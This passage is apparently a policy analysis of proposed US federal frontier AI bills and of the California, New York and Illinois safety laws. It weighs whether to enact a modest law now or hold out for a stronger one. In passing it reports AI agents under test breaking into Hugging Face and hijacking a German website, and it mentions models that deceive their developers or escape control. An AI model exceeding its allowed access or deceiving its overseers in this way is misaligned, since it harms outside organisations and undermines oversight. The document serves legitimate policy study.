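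Some delay is hard to avoid. CAISI would have to hire evaluators, arrange access to companies' most secret systems and write standards for risks that nobody yet measures well. The consumer bureau and the 2022 cyber reporting law both started slowly. H.R. 9925 had the opposite problem, because it gave a new office only 180 days to issue regulations. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that this office would have had no special authority to hire. The short deadline would not have produced regulations any sooner if the office had been unable to meet it.

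The sponsors could shorten the gap by starting incident reports and published safety plans earlier than the rest. Both require little from an agency, and they would give the secretary some of the information needed to use the emergency power.

### How ready the three are

The table applies some of the earlier tests as of early December 2026. Grades that refer to the July bill assume that Trahan's revision kept the same terms.

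| Test | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | |
| Legal stage | Partly met: full text, no committee vote | Partly met: announced December 3, no committee vote | Partly met: discussion draft |
| Definitions | Partly met: July bill let the computing threshold rise but not fall | Uncertain: depends on which models need approval | Partly met: agency can update standards, but growth in capabilities is hard to define |
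| **Coalition** | | | |
| Sponsors | Not met: no Republican | Not met: no Republican | Partly met: two Democrats and one Republican |
| Companion bill | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| **Implementation** | | | |
| Agency capacity | Not met: new regulator, though verifiers would do much of the work | Not met: new regulator would also have to decide on releases | Not met: CAISI would need many more staff |
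| Dates | Partly met: emergency power at once in the July bill, most duties after a year | Uncertain: approvals need a working regulator and verifiers | Partly met: emergency orders almost at once, most measures after 18 months |

Trahan's text is probably the most ready, because research groups, companies and other members have been criticizing versions of it since June. Its coalition is weaker than in July, when three Republicans sponsored H.R. 9925. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, but it has just one, in the House, and would need far more support in the Senate.

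The three newer proposals have public texts, which the Thune-Klobuchar proposal lacked in September 2026 despite its powerful sponsors. None of the three has a sponsor who controls a committee or a chamber's schedule. No committee has reported any of them, so no committee majority has yet accepted any of their language.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force may be making one part of the work easier by setting a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If companies comply, the organizations that the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts depend on will have clients and some experience before Congress votes. But the White House could also cite those auditors as a reason not to have a law, as it did with its voluntary reviews earlier in the autumn.

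### Starting again on January 3

When the new Congress meets, sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these proposals that are already bills. They can introduce the SAFE draft, which had no bill number when they released it, as a bill then. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act with only a month left, but it can still serve as a starting point for the next Congress. None of the three has had a committee vote, so starting over will involve little more than paperwork and signing up cosponsors again.

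The change of majority matters more. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would be the natural place for a bill that creates a regulator in the Commerce Department. In October she published her own framework, which calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. That is compatible with much of the MONITOR and SAFE proposals, so she may put language from one or both into her own bill, as Warren Magnuson did with Abraham Ribicoff's car safety bill in 1966.

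In the House, a revised FRONTIER Act would probably go to the same two committees as the July bill. The SAFE draft's liability rules could also bring in the Judiciary Committee. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were working with the committees of jurisdiction to seek comments on their text. This may prevent some of the disputes that otherwise begin after a bill is referred.

Some senators want a new committee on AI. In September, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create a bipartisan select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress, citing Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). On September 29, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a similar committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee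 on AI*). In his November letter, Hickenlooper suggested a select committee that would complement the existing ones.

The question then became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, proposed a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers instead. The committee would develop legislation and hear from a range of experts, while existing committees would oversee the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen argued that AI concerns every standing committee in the Senate. A spokesperson for Schumer said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January.

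A new committee could collect expertise in one place and examine how the three proposals fit together, but it could also slow them down. The Senate would have to agree on its members, staff and powers, and a joint committee would need the House's agreement too. Select committees often lack the power to report bills, so Cantwell's committee might have to repeat its work. That would partly justify Kennedy's complaint in September that another study would only cause delay. If the new committee could report bills, the existing chairs would have a reason to resist it.

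Schumer and Van Hollen disagree less about what a law should contain. Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a ban on AI that improves itself beyond human control. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation on AI's risks. Hickenlooper also asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. The SAFE draft's limits on development therefore have more support in the Senate than its list of House sponsors suggests.

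### Whether the defense bill could carry any of it

The annual defense authorization bill is the most obvious way around a crowded schedule, because Congress nearly always passes it. Senator Schiff considered using it to limit AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to an Axios report republished by Schiff's office (2026) in March. By November the bill was also the subject of a dispute over export controls, according to Hendrix and Jackson.

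The new frontier proposals came too late to have much chance of being included in the 2026 bill. Their sponsors had a month before the 119th Congress ended, and no committee had examined the texts. In October some Democrats had worried that Republicans would use those weeks to push through a bill with preemption, but Hashim and Irwin expected none of the frontier bills to pass that year.

The 2027 defense bill is a better prospect, at least for short sections that can work on their own. Congress could authorize money and hiring for CAISI, or require developers to report serious incidents, without settling the argument over licensing. It could also include the SAFE draft's emergency power, preferably with incident reporting so that the secretary would learn of dangers in time. The MONITOR Act would be harder to divide, because an approval requirement is useless without a regulator and evaluations.

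Rules for commercial AI companies are less related to defense than Schiff's proposal on weapons, so House leaders might need a special rule to include them in the defense bill. The leaders of the armed services committees would also have to accept text outside their usual subject and risk a presidential veto of the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet companies, and Congress overrode the veto.

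## State frontier AI laws as templates for a federal act

If Congress wanted a short section on incident reporting for the 2027 defense bill, it could start from existing state laws. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI safety law since September 2025, and all three require developers to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, which enacted its law on its second attempt.

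### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Its main provisions would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down, test it extensively before launch, and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the bill also put obligations on companies that supply computing power. Eight California members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the state debate, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

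Newsom then commissioned an expert report, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on disclosure. The Senate had passed it 37–0 before its last Assembly hearing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill had no shutdown or testing requirements, and it gave developers 15 days to report most incidents.

In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53 to require AI developers to hire an independent evaluator, but they removed the requirement before final passage. New York legislators dropped a similar requirement from their bill after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

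### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier developer by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, much like those in H.R. 9925. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so the state can only enforce what the company has promised.

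The reports on new models and the confidential summaries of internal-use risks also resemble those in H.R. 9925, except that only large developers have to include risk assessments in their public reports.

H.R. 9925 adapted its four kinds of critical safety incident from the state definition. Under the state laws, however, unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured.

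New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced its text on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended act requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which may make a vague framework harder to defend. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by leaving an investigation unfinished. A new state office can write rules, including additional reporting requirements.

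Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law's transparency and framework rules, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor independence rules resemble those in H.R. 9925. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can request access, but the company can keep its redactions, which might conceal some of the most useful findings.

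California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower laws. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

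| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Mostly January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
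| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

### Why enacted text is useful after an incident

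Lobbyists, committees and a governor have already argued over the definitions in California's law, a stage most of the federal bills have not reached. Two more legislatures have accepted those definitions with few changes. All three state laws use the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as H.R. 9925 and Anthropic's draft. Members of Congress in a hurry could adopt those thresholds without debating again what counts as a catastrophe.

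Companies would also find it harder to call the duties unworkable. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed with broad bipartisan support, according to the Daily Herald. A sponsor in Congress could cite that bipartisan support to answer the charge that only Democratic states want such rules, though it doesn't guarantee Republican votes.

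Familiar statutory text can still be out of date. The 10^26 threshold, like the one in S. 2938, does not adjust for more efficient training. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### What SB 53's first year has shown

By early December 2026 only California's law was in force, and much of the evidence about it was secret. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive them, but possibly with companies' trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The first anonymized yearly summary is due in 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported. California's attorney general does not appear to have sought any penalties under the law. The frameworks are public, but Bullock's example of xAI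 shows that a company can comply with a vague one.

The most useful evidence comes from an incident that SB 53 did not cover. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. This is unsurprising, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the damage came near the statute's $1 billion threshold. The rule on unauthorized access covers someone getting into a frontier model's weights, not a model getting into another company's systems.

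The requirement of actual harm is a better explanation than KQED's second reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to produce it, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

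In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed the law, although Lehane lists it among those OpenAI has supported. OpenAI's proposal would require a company to notify another organization promptly in writing if, during development or testing, the company's model got past that organization's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or data. SB 53 requires reports to the state but not to the organization that a model has attacked.

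Supporters of SB 53 expected to learn from such problems. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own safeguards while the state checks their claims. It adds that SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI, and that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. If Congress had copied the incident definition in 2025, the federal act would have had the same gap.

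### Reverse federalism and the risk of a ceiling

In his September version of OpenAI's "reverse federalism" argument, Lehane says that states converging on similar safeguards create a national baseline in practice, which Congress can later put into federal law. Until then, he argues, states should keep passing laws. CSIS similarly argues for treating states as test beds. It compared six state bills with international and company frameworks and found four common elements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Congress could begin with those and leave audits, on which the states differ, for separate negotiation.

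Critics worry that a federal law could adopt the states' minimum requirements and stop states from going further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made part of this case in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It objected that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies are following their frameworks, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom, who said the law "does a little, not enough".

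What New York and Illinois did next supports the objection. If Congress had adopted SB 53 in late 2025 and overridden state laws on the same subjects, New York could not have shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours and Illinois could not have required audits. Lehane says that harmonizing the rules does not mean freezing them. But OpenAI's June blueprint would have overridden state laws on the same risks, so only Congress or a federal agency could have tightened the rules after the federal law passed.

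The duties common to all three state laws can also be a misleading guide to what a federal bill might include, because they partly reflect what industry would accept. State legislators often got a bill through by removing whatever companies opposed most. CSIS found, for example, that the shutdown requirement had disappeared from the newer state bills and appeared to lack support, but both of the federal kill switch bills of 2026 revived it.

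Congress could avoid the ceiling by adopting the state baseline without overriding stricter state laws. Companies would then lose some of the uniformity they want from a federal law, which is why preemption became the main bargaining point in the Great American AI Act.

### Rewriting the reporting duty for federal use

Incident reporting is a good test of how much Congress could copy from SB 53, because the duty is short and makes sense without the rest of the law. The table shows one way to convert it into a federal provision.

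| Element | SB 53 | Federal version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Copy, adding a link to interstate or foreign commerce |
| What counts | Four kinds of incident, two of which require death or injury | Copy the four, remove the injury requirement and add break-ins to outside systems |
| Contents of the report | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Copy |
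| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, keeping the 24-hour rule |
| Receiving agency | State Office of Emergency Services | Name a federal agency and fund it |
| Secrecy | Exempt from the state public records law | Exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act, with procedures for classified material |
| Enforcement | State attorney general can seek fines from large developers | US attorney general can seek fines from any frontier developer |
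| Other governments' rules | State can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule | Leave state laws in force and send the states copies |
| Yearly summary | To the legislature and governor | To Congress |

The central sentence could read: "A frontier developer shall report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that the incident occurred." This is close to New York's rule, apart from the agency's name.

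Small edits to the state laws' wording can change what a federal act covers. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft of the Great American AI Act followed the state laws closely but left out models that deceive their developers. The draft also removed the requirement of actual harm. H.R. 9925 restored the deception category in July and still did not require death or injury for a loss of control, so it is a better starting point for the definition than SB 53. However, it did not expressly mention a model breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI's proposed notice rule could supply some of that wording.

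California gave the job of receiving reports to an existing emergency office, Cal OES, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page includes information for developers about the law. There is no exact federal equivalent. CAISI understands the models but has a small budget and is not an emergency service. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has more experience with urgent reports, but less with biological risks or models that deceive their developers. Under SB 53, a developer must contact whichever authority is appropriate about an imminent danger. A federal law could save time by naming one contact that is staffed day and night and must alert other agencies.

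Reports under a federal act might contain classified information, such as how a model helped design a biological weapon or found a weakness in a military network. SB 53 restricts access to companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but it has no procedure for handling classified information. A federal version would need a secure way to submit reports, staff with security clearances, and a rule on what Congress and the states could see. Drafters would also have to reconsider SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from lawful federal activity. That exclusion makes sense in a state law, but in a federal law it might let a developer avoid reporting an accident on a military system.

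**Enforcement.** SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. A laboratory with revenue below $500 million could hide an incident without risking a fine under that law. Congress could close this gap in a federal version by dropping "large" from the penalty clause. It would also have to decide whether the agency could demand documents after receiving a report, a power that H.R. 9925 did not include.

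Congress may be able to prevent much of the duplicate reporting without preempting state law. California and New York can let developers meet the state reporting duty by following a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois has a similar provision that covers its whole act, not just reporting, but it applies only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits.

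These provisions are a reason to choose a 72-hour federal deadline. A 15-day deadline would probably not count as equivalent in New York, so companies would still have to meet the state's deadline separately. A 72-hour rule could satisfy both California and New York. It would not satisfy Illinois unless the federal act also required audits, so companies there might still have to file twice.

All three state laws accept a federal guidance document as well as a statute, so CAISI could publish reporting standards before Congress acts. If California approved those standards, failing to meet them would violate state law, but only for developers that had chosen to follow them.

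### What Congress would still have to write

None of the three laws lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model, a power that the newer federal proposals include. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

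If a company releases a model that exceeds the level of risk allowed by its own framework, California could seek a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be fined. The model would remain available. The company could also change its framework before the release and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

The laws do not provide for government testing either, so a federal act that copied them would still depend on what companies found and chose to disclose. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could limit its coverage of military uses of AI.

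On September 3, 2026, five sponsors of the state laws, Wiener and four legislators from New York and Illinois, called the summer's hacking incidents a "warning shot" for everyone. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let outside bodies verify that they were following it. The sponsors thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but none of their laws requires a company to slow down.

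Bores and colleagues turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they did not want the agreement to replace state, federal or international action. Wiener still thought Newsom should have chosen SB 1047, which had shutdown and audit requirements that SB 53 lacks.

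## Enact a modest AI law now, or hold out for a stronger one

California legislators passed a strong AI bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and they enacted a weaker one a year later. Members of Congress who want a strong federal law may soon face a similar choice between supporting a modest law and holding out for a stronger one. A modest law would require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. A strong one would also let the government test models and stop dangerous ones. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats cannot override a veto on their own. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for a light-touch law.

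### The case for acting now

Congress may never get a chance to pass a strong law. In September, Senator Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. Even overwhelming support in one chamber may not be enough. At a 2024 hearing, Senator Blumenthal cited the Senate's 91–3 vote for the Kids Online Safety Act as a sign of what the parties could do together, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). The bill died at the end of that Congress without a vote in the full House.

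In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Salib (2025) defended New York's RAISE bill against critics who preferred a better-drafted federal law. He argued that rejecting an available law makes sense only for people who can describe a better one and have reason to expect it. Supporters of a strong federal law can now point to the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft as better laws, but the threat of a veto makes it much harder to justify expecting such a law before 2029. New York enacted the RAISE Act, but with maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million, down from $10 million to $30 million in the version Salib defended.

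Congress might also respond to public pressure with a law on a different subject. In *The Night Before Preemption*, the AI policy writer Leicht argues that safety advocates lose influence within their own coalition as AI becomes a bigger political issue. Their requests are narrow, and politicians have many other popular ways to act against AI companies. In September, for example, House leaders planned a vote on data centers' effect on electricity bills but none on frontier safety. Leicht concludes that advocates can block their opponents by stalling, but cannot get their own law that way.

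If a chance to pass a stronger law does come, it may come only after irreversible harm. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said that many people working on AI safety fear it will take an accident like Chernobyl to bring action, according to Grabien's *Fmr. OpenAI Member Helen Toner on AI Regulation from Congress*. Toner hoped that incidents in which nobody was hurt might be enough, but in September 2026 they were not.

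A disaster could also unfold too quickly for a bill drafted in advance to help. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) therefore calls for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. An attack by AI agents might do its damage in hours, while the 2008 bank rescue, the fastest of the five earlier laws, became law 18 days after Lehman failed.

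An early law would give the government time to build expertise. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. Toner told senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that no agreed methods existed for measuring how capable or risky a model is. Toner called a "wait and see" policy inadequate and recommended steps such as transparency rules, licensed auditors and research on measurement. These would help officials notice new dangers and increase oversight later.

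The last premise is that Congress writes worse laws in a panic. Winter and Bullock think an unprepared government might regulate too harshly, or hurt the industry without helping the public. Romano made a related complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley. But the premise is a better argument for drafting a strong law early than for passing a modest one. A committee could examine and correct a strong bill before a shock, leaving less to improvise afterward.

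### The case for holding out

Opponents of a modest law fear that it would satisfy the demand for action. Hashim warned that Anthropic's draft could "slam" the policy window shut, and argued that advocates should have been asking for a stronger bill by October because political conditions had changed since the FRONTIER Act's introduction in July.

A modest law could also weaken advocates' bargaining position. Many companies want a single national rule enough to accept some federal duties in exchange. Once Congress overrides state laws, they have much less reason to accept stronger ones.

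A federal law that preempts state laws might also remove more protection than it adds. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said of the Great American AI Act draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Bullock worried most about losing laws that states might pass in the next few years. A strong law could have the same drawback. The Thune-Klobuchar draft would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

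Early definitions may also be hard to change later. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory systems are difficult to change once they exist. They also warn that governments are bad at predicting technology, and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to regulate home taping, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The AI threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated too, and it may be hard to remove because three states and several federal bills already use it.

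Both sides appeal to the speed of AI progress. Salib noted that language models had gone from "useless curiosities" to elite programmers in about four years, so waiting for a better law could be very harmful. Hashim cited an Anthropic co-founder's view that AI might fully automate its own improvement in 2027, which would make a rigid law go out of date sooner. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to act early only if someone can update the law without another long fight in Congress.

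### The view that little new law is needed

Other writers doubt that Congress needs to do much. The R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025) counts 441 federal agencies and notes that many, including those for medicines, aviation and securities, already oversee AI in their fields. It warns that redundant rules would slow useful products. Lawfare's *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* argues that existing statutes can often cover a new technology. It treats nuclear weapons as an exception, because no existing law fit them and Congress had to pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

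Some Democrats also oppose slowing AI down. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo of California wrote that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that a slowdown would let China set the rules. He proposed job training and faster permits for data centers that pay for their own power. The article is about jobs and electricity, so it does not settle whether frontier models need safety rules.

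The argument for relying on existing law is strongest for AI products in fields that already have a regulator. It is weaker for models still being tested, as OpenAI's were when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It is also weaker in the Fable 5 case, where the administration had to use export controls because it had no law designed for the purpose. Londono warns against meeting every advance in AI with panic and heavier regulation, but officials may be more likely to react that way without a settled procedure.

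R Street wants some new federal legislation, including a baseline AI law and preemption of state rules it considers excessive. For people who value those rules, a law that mainly preempted them could be worse than no federal law.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these premises interact. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Let *V* be the value of a strong law and *v* the value of a modest one, where zero is the value of keeping existing state laws and passing nothing in Congress. Let *s* be the value of the state protections that the modest law displaces. The chance of a strong law is *p* if Congress waits and *p* − *d* if it passes the modest law. Assume that a strong law would replace the modest one.

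Waiting is then worth *pV*. If Congress acts now, it still has a chance of *p* − *d* of passing the strong law later. Otherwise the country keeps the modest law and loses the displaced state protections, for a net value of *v* − *s*. Acting now is therefore worth (*p* − *d*)*V* + (1 − *p* + *d*)(*v* − *s*), which is more than waiting when:

(*v* − *s*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > *dV*

The table sets *V* = 1, *v* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.3 throughout.

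| Assumption about the modest law | *s* | *d* | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces no state protections | 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1 | Act |
| Displaces state protections worth almost as much as itself | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | Wait |
| Displaces nothing but ends any chance of a strong law | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Equal |
| Displaces a lot but makes a strong law more likely | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.03 | −0.1 | Act |

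With *d* at 0.1, acting is better than waiting only if *s* is below 0.175, a little more than half the value of the modest law. Steinhauser's standard, that a law should protect at least as much as it preempts, is therefore too lenient if the law also makes a stronger one less likely. A modest law without preemption does well even on pessimistic assumptions. In this example, waiting matches acting only if the modest law removes all chance of a strong one.

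*d* would be negative if the modest law made a strong one more likely. Incident reports could reveal dangers that companies had kept private. A new agency could develop tests and ask Congress for more power. Companies might object less to new duties once they had staff handling the old ones. Bullock similarly argues that even if the Commerce Department carried out the June draft poorly at first, the legal structure would be there when political pressure increased.

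The formula leaves out harm that occurs before any strong law could pass. If the modest law prevented such harm, the value of preventing it would be added to the left side. In the second row, a value above 0.06 would make acting the better choice.

It also assumes that the strong law would be good. If half the strong laws that Congress might pass after a disaster were worthless, the average *V* would fall to 0.5 and the right side of the second row would be 0.05, only slightly above the left. The formula errs in the other direction by ignoring the possibility that states will pass better laws while Congress waits, which would make preemption more harmful.

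### What earlier laws suggest

The 1938 drug law is an example of a modest law that Congress later strengthened. It covered only safety, but that was enough to keep thalidomide off general sale in the United States. By 1962, when Congress also required drugs to be effective, the FDA was established enough to enforce the new rule. But Congress strengthened the law only after 24 years and a disaster abroad, and no one can know whether it would have acted sooner without the first law.

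After Arthur Levitt's compromise on auditors, Congress passed a stronger law much sooner, enacting Sarbanes-Oxley in less than two years. The compromise helped opponents of stronger rules at first, because the House bill of 2002 built on it and went little further.

The history of consumer credit law supports holding out. States lost most of their control over interest rates while Congress relied on disclosure laws, and even the consumer bureau, created after a financial crisis, is not allowed to cap them. In the formula, *s* was large, and the federal replacement never made up for it.

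Holding out for a stronger bill can leave the country without a federal law for years, as happened with general privacy legislation. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill 53–2, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would replace their state's stronger protections. California kept its law, but R Street was still asking Congress for a federal privacy bill in August 2025.

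Four cases are too few to estimate *d*, but they suggest that it depends on what the modest law takes away. The drug and auditing measures left supporters of stronger rules no worse off, while in consumer credit, states lost powers they had been using.

### Sunsets, reviews and delegated standards

A sunset clause could limit the damage from a weak law, depending on what expires. If the federal duties expire, companies can end them by blocking a renewal vote. If only the preemption expires, companies that want a national rule have to bargain with Congress again. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended both after three years, but H.R. 9925 made the preemption permanent.

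Three years is a long time in AI, and Congress often renews temporary laws. In 2006 it made 14 of the PATRIOT Act's 16 temporary provisions permanent. It extended the other two, including roving wiretaps for foreign intelligence, several times before they lapsed in 2020. The June draft would also have extended a temporary law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was about to expire, through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Bullock says the draft would have updated that law too. A sunset therefore gives reformers a good chance to propose changes, but most of the old text may survive.

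Review clauses, such as California's yearly recommendations on definitions or the yearly plans in S. 2938, are weaker because they produce advice that legislators can ignore. Congress could commit to voting by a fixed date, though either chamber can change its own rules.

Delegated standards let an agency update a law without waiting for Congress. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, who argues that a federal regime that preempts many state safety laws should at least be able to "evolve in time". The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. Bullock considered this power one of the draft's main advantages over the state laws.

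Delegation also has risks. An agency may take years to write the standards, as with the 2022 cyber reporting law, and a hostile director can stop using the agency's powers, as happened at the consumer bureau. Bullock adds that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad grants of authority generously, so Congress should state the most important enforcement powers explicitly.

Congress could reduce these risks by writing the consequences into the statute and leaving only the measurement to the agency. In testimony, Toner pointed to "if-then commitments", voluntary company policies under which stricter safeguards apply once a model reaches a certain capability. A statute could work the same way, for example by requiring government approval for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Congress would have to vote only once, but the law would work only if companies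 could not easily game the tests.

### A narrow law with a stronger draft in reserve

Advocates could also do both. Congress could pass a narrow law on incident reporting, whistleblowers and funding for CAISI, without preemption, while sponsors kept a stronger bill up to date. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that a federal framework does not have to resolve every question about state authority. Knapp works for Steinhauser's group, which lobbies for AI safety laws. Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict rules for now, recommend building the government's capacity first. They urge people who want more restrictive policies to support that work while still campaigning for those policies.

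This approach keeps *s* at zero and probably keeps *d* low. Companies that dislike the differences among state laws would still want a national rule, so they would have a reason to negotiate over the stronger bill.

The votes for a narrow bill would be hard to get. Senator Cruz has insisted that any federal standard deal with the state laws, and a narrow bill would not. Suppose a rival bill includes limited preemption, with *s* at 0.1 and the other values as in the table's first row. By the formula, passing it would be worth 0.06 more than waiting, compared with 0.14 for the narrow bill, which has no preemption. The narrow bill would then be the better one to pursue unless its chance of passing was less than about 43 percent of the rival's.

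Sponsors would also have to keep working on the stronger draft after the narrow law passed, when interest and funding might fall. The Center for AI Policy revised its model bill only once before it closed. The narrow law could help if its incident reports went to the committees responsible for AI. Drafters could then check their definitions against real cases, as California's legislators can now do with the Hugging Face breach that SB 53 failed to cover.
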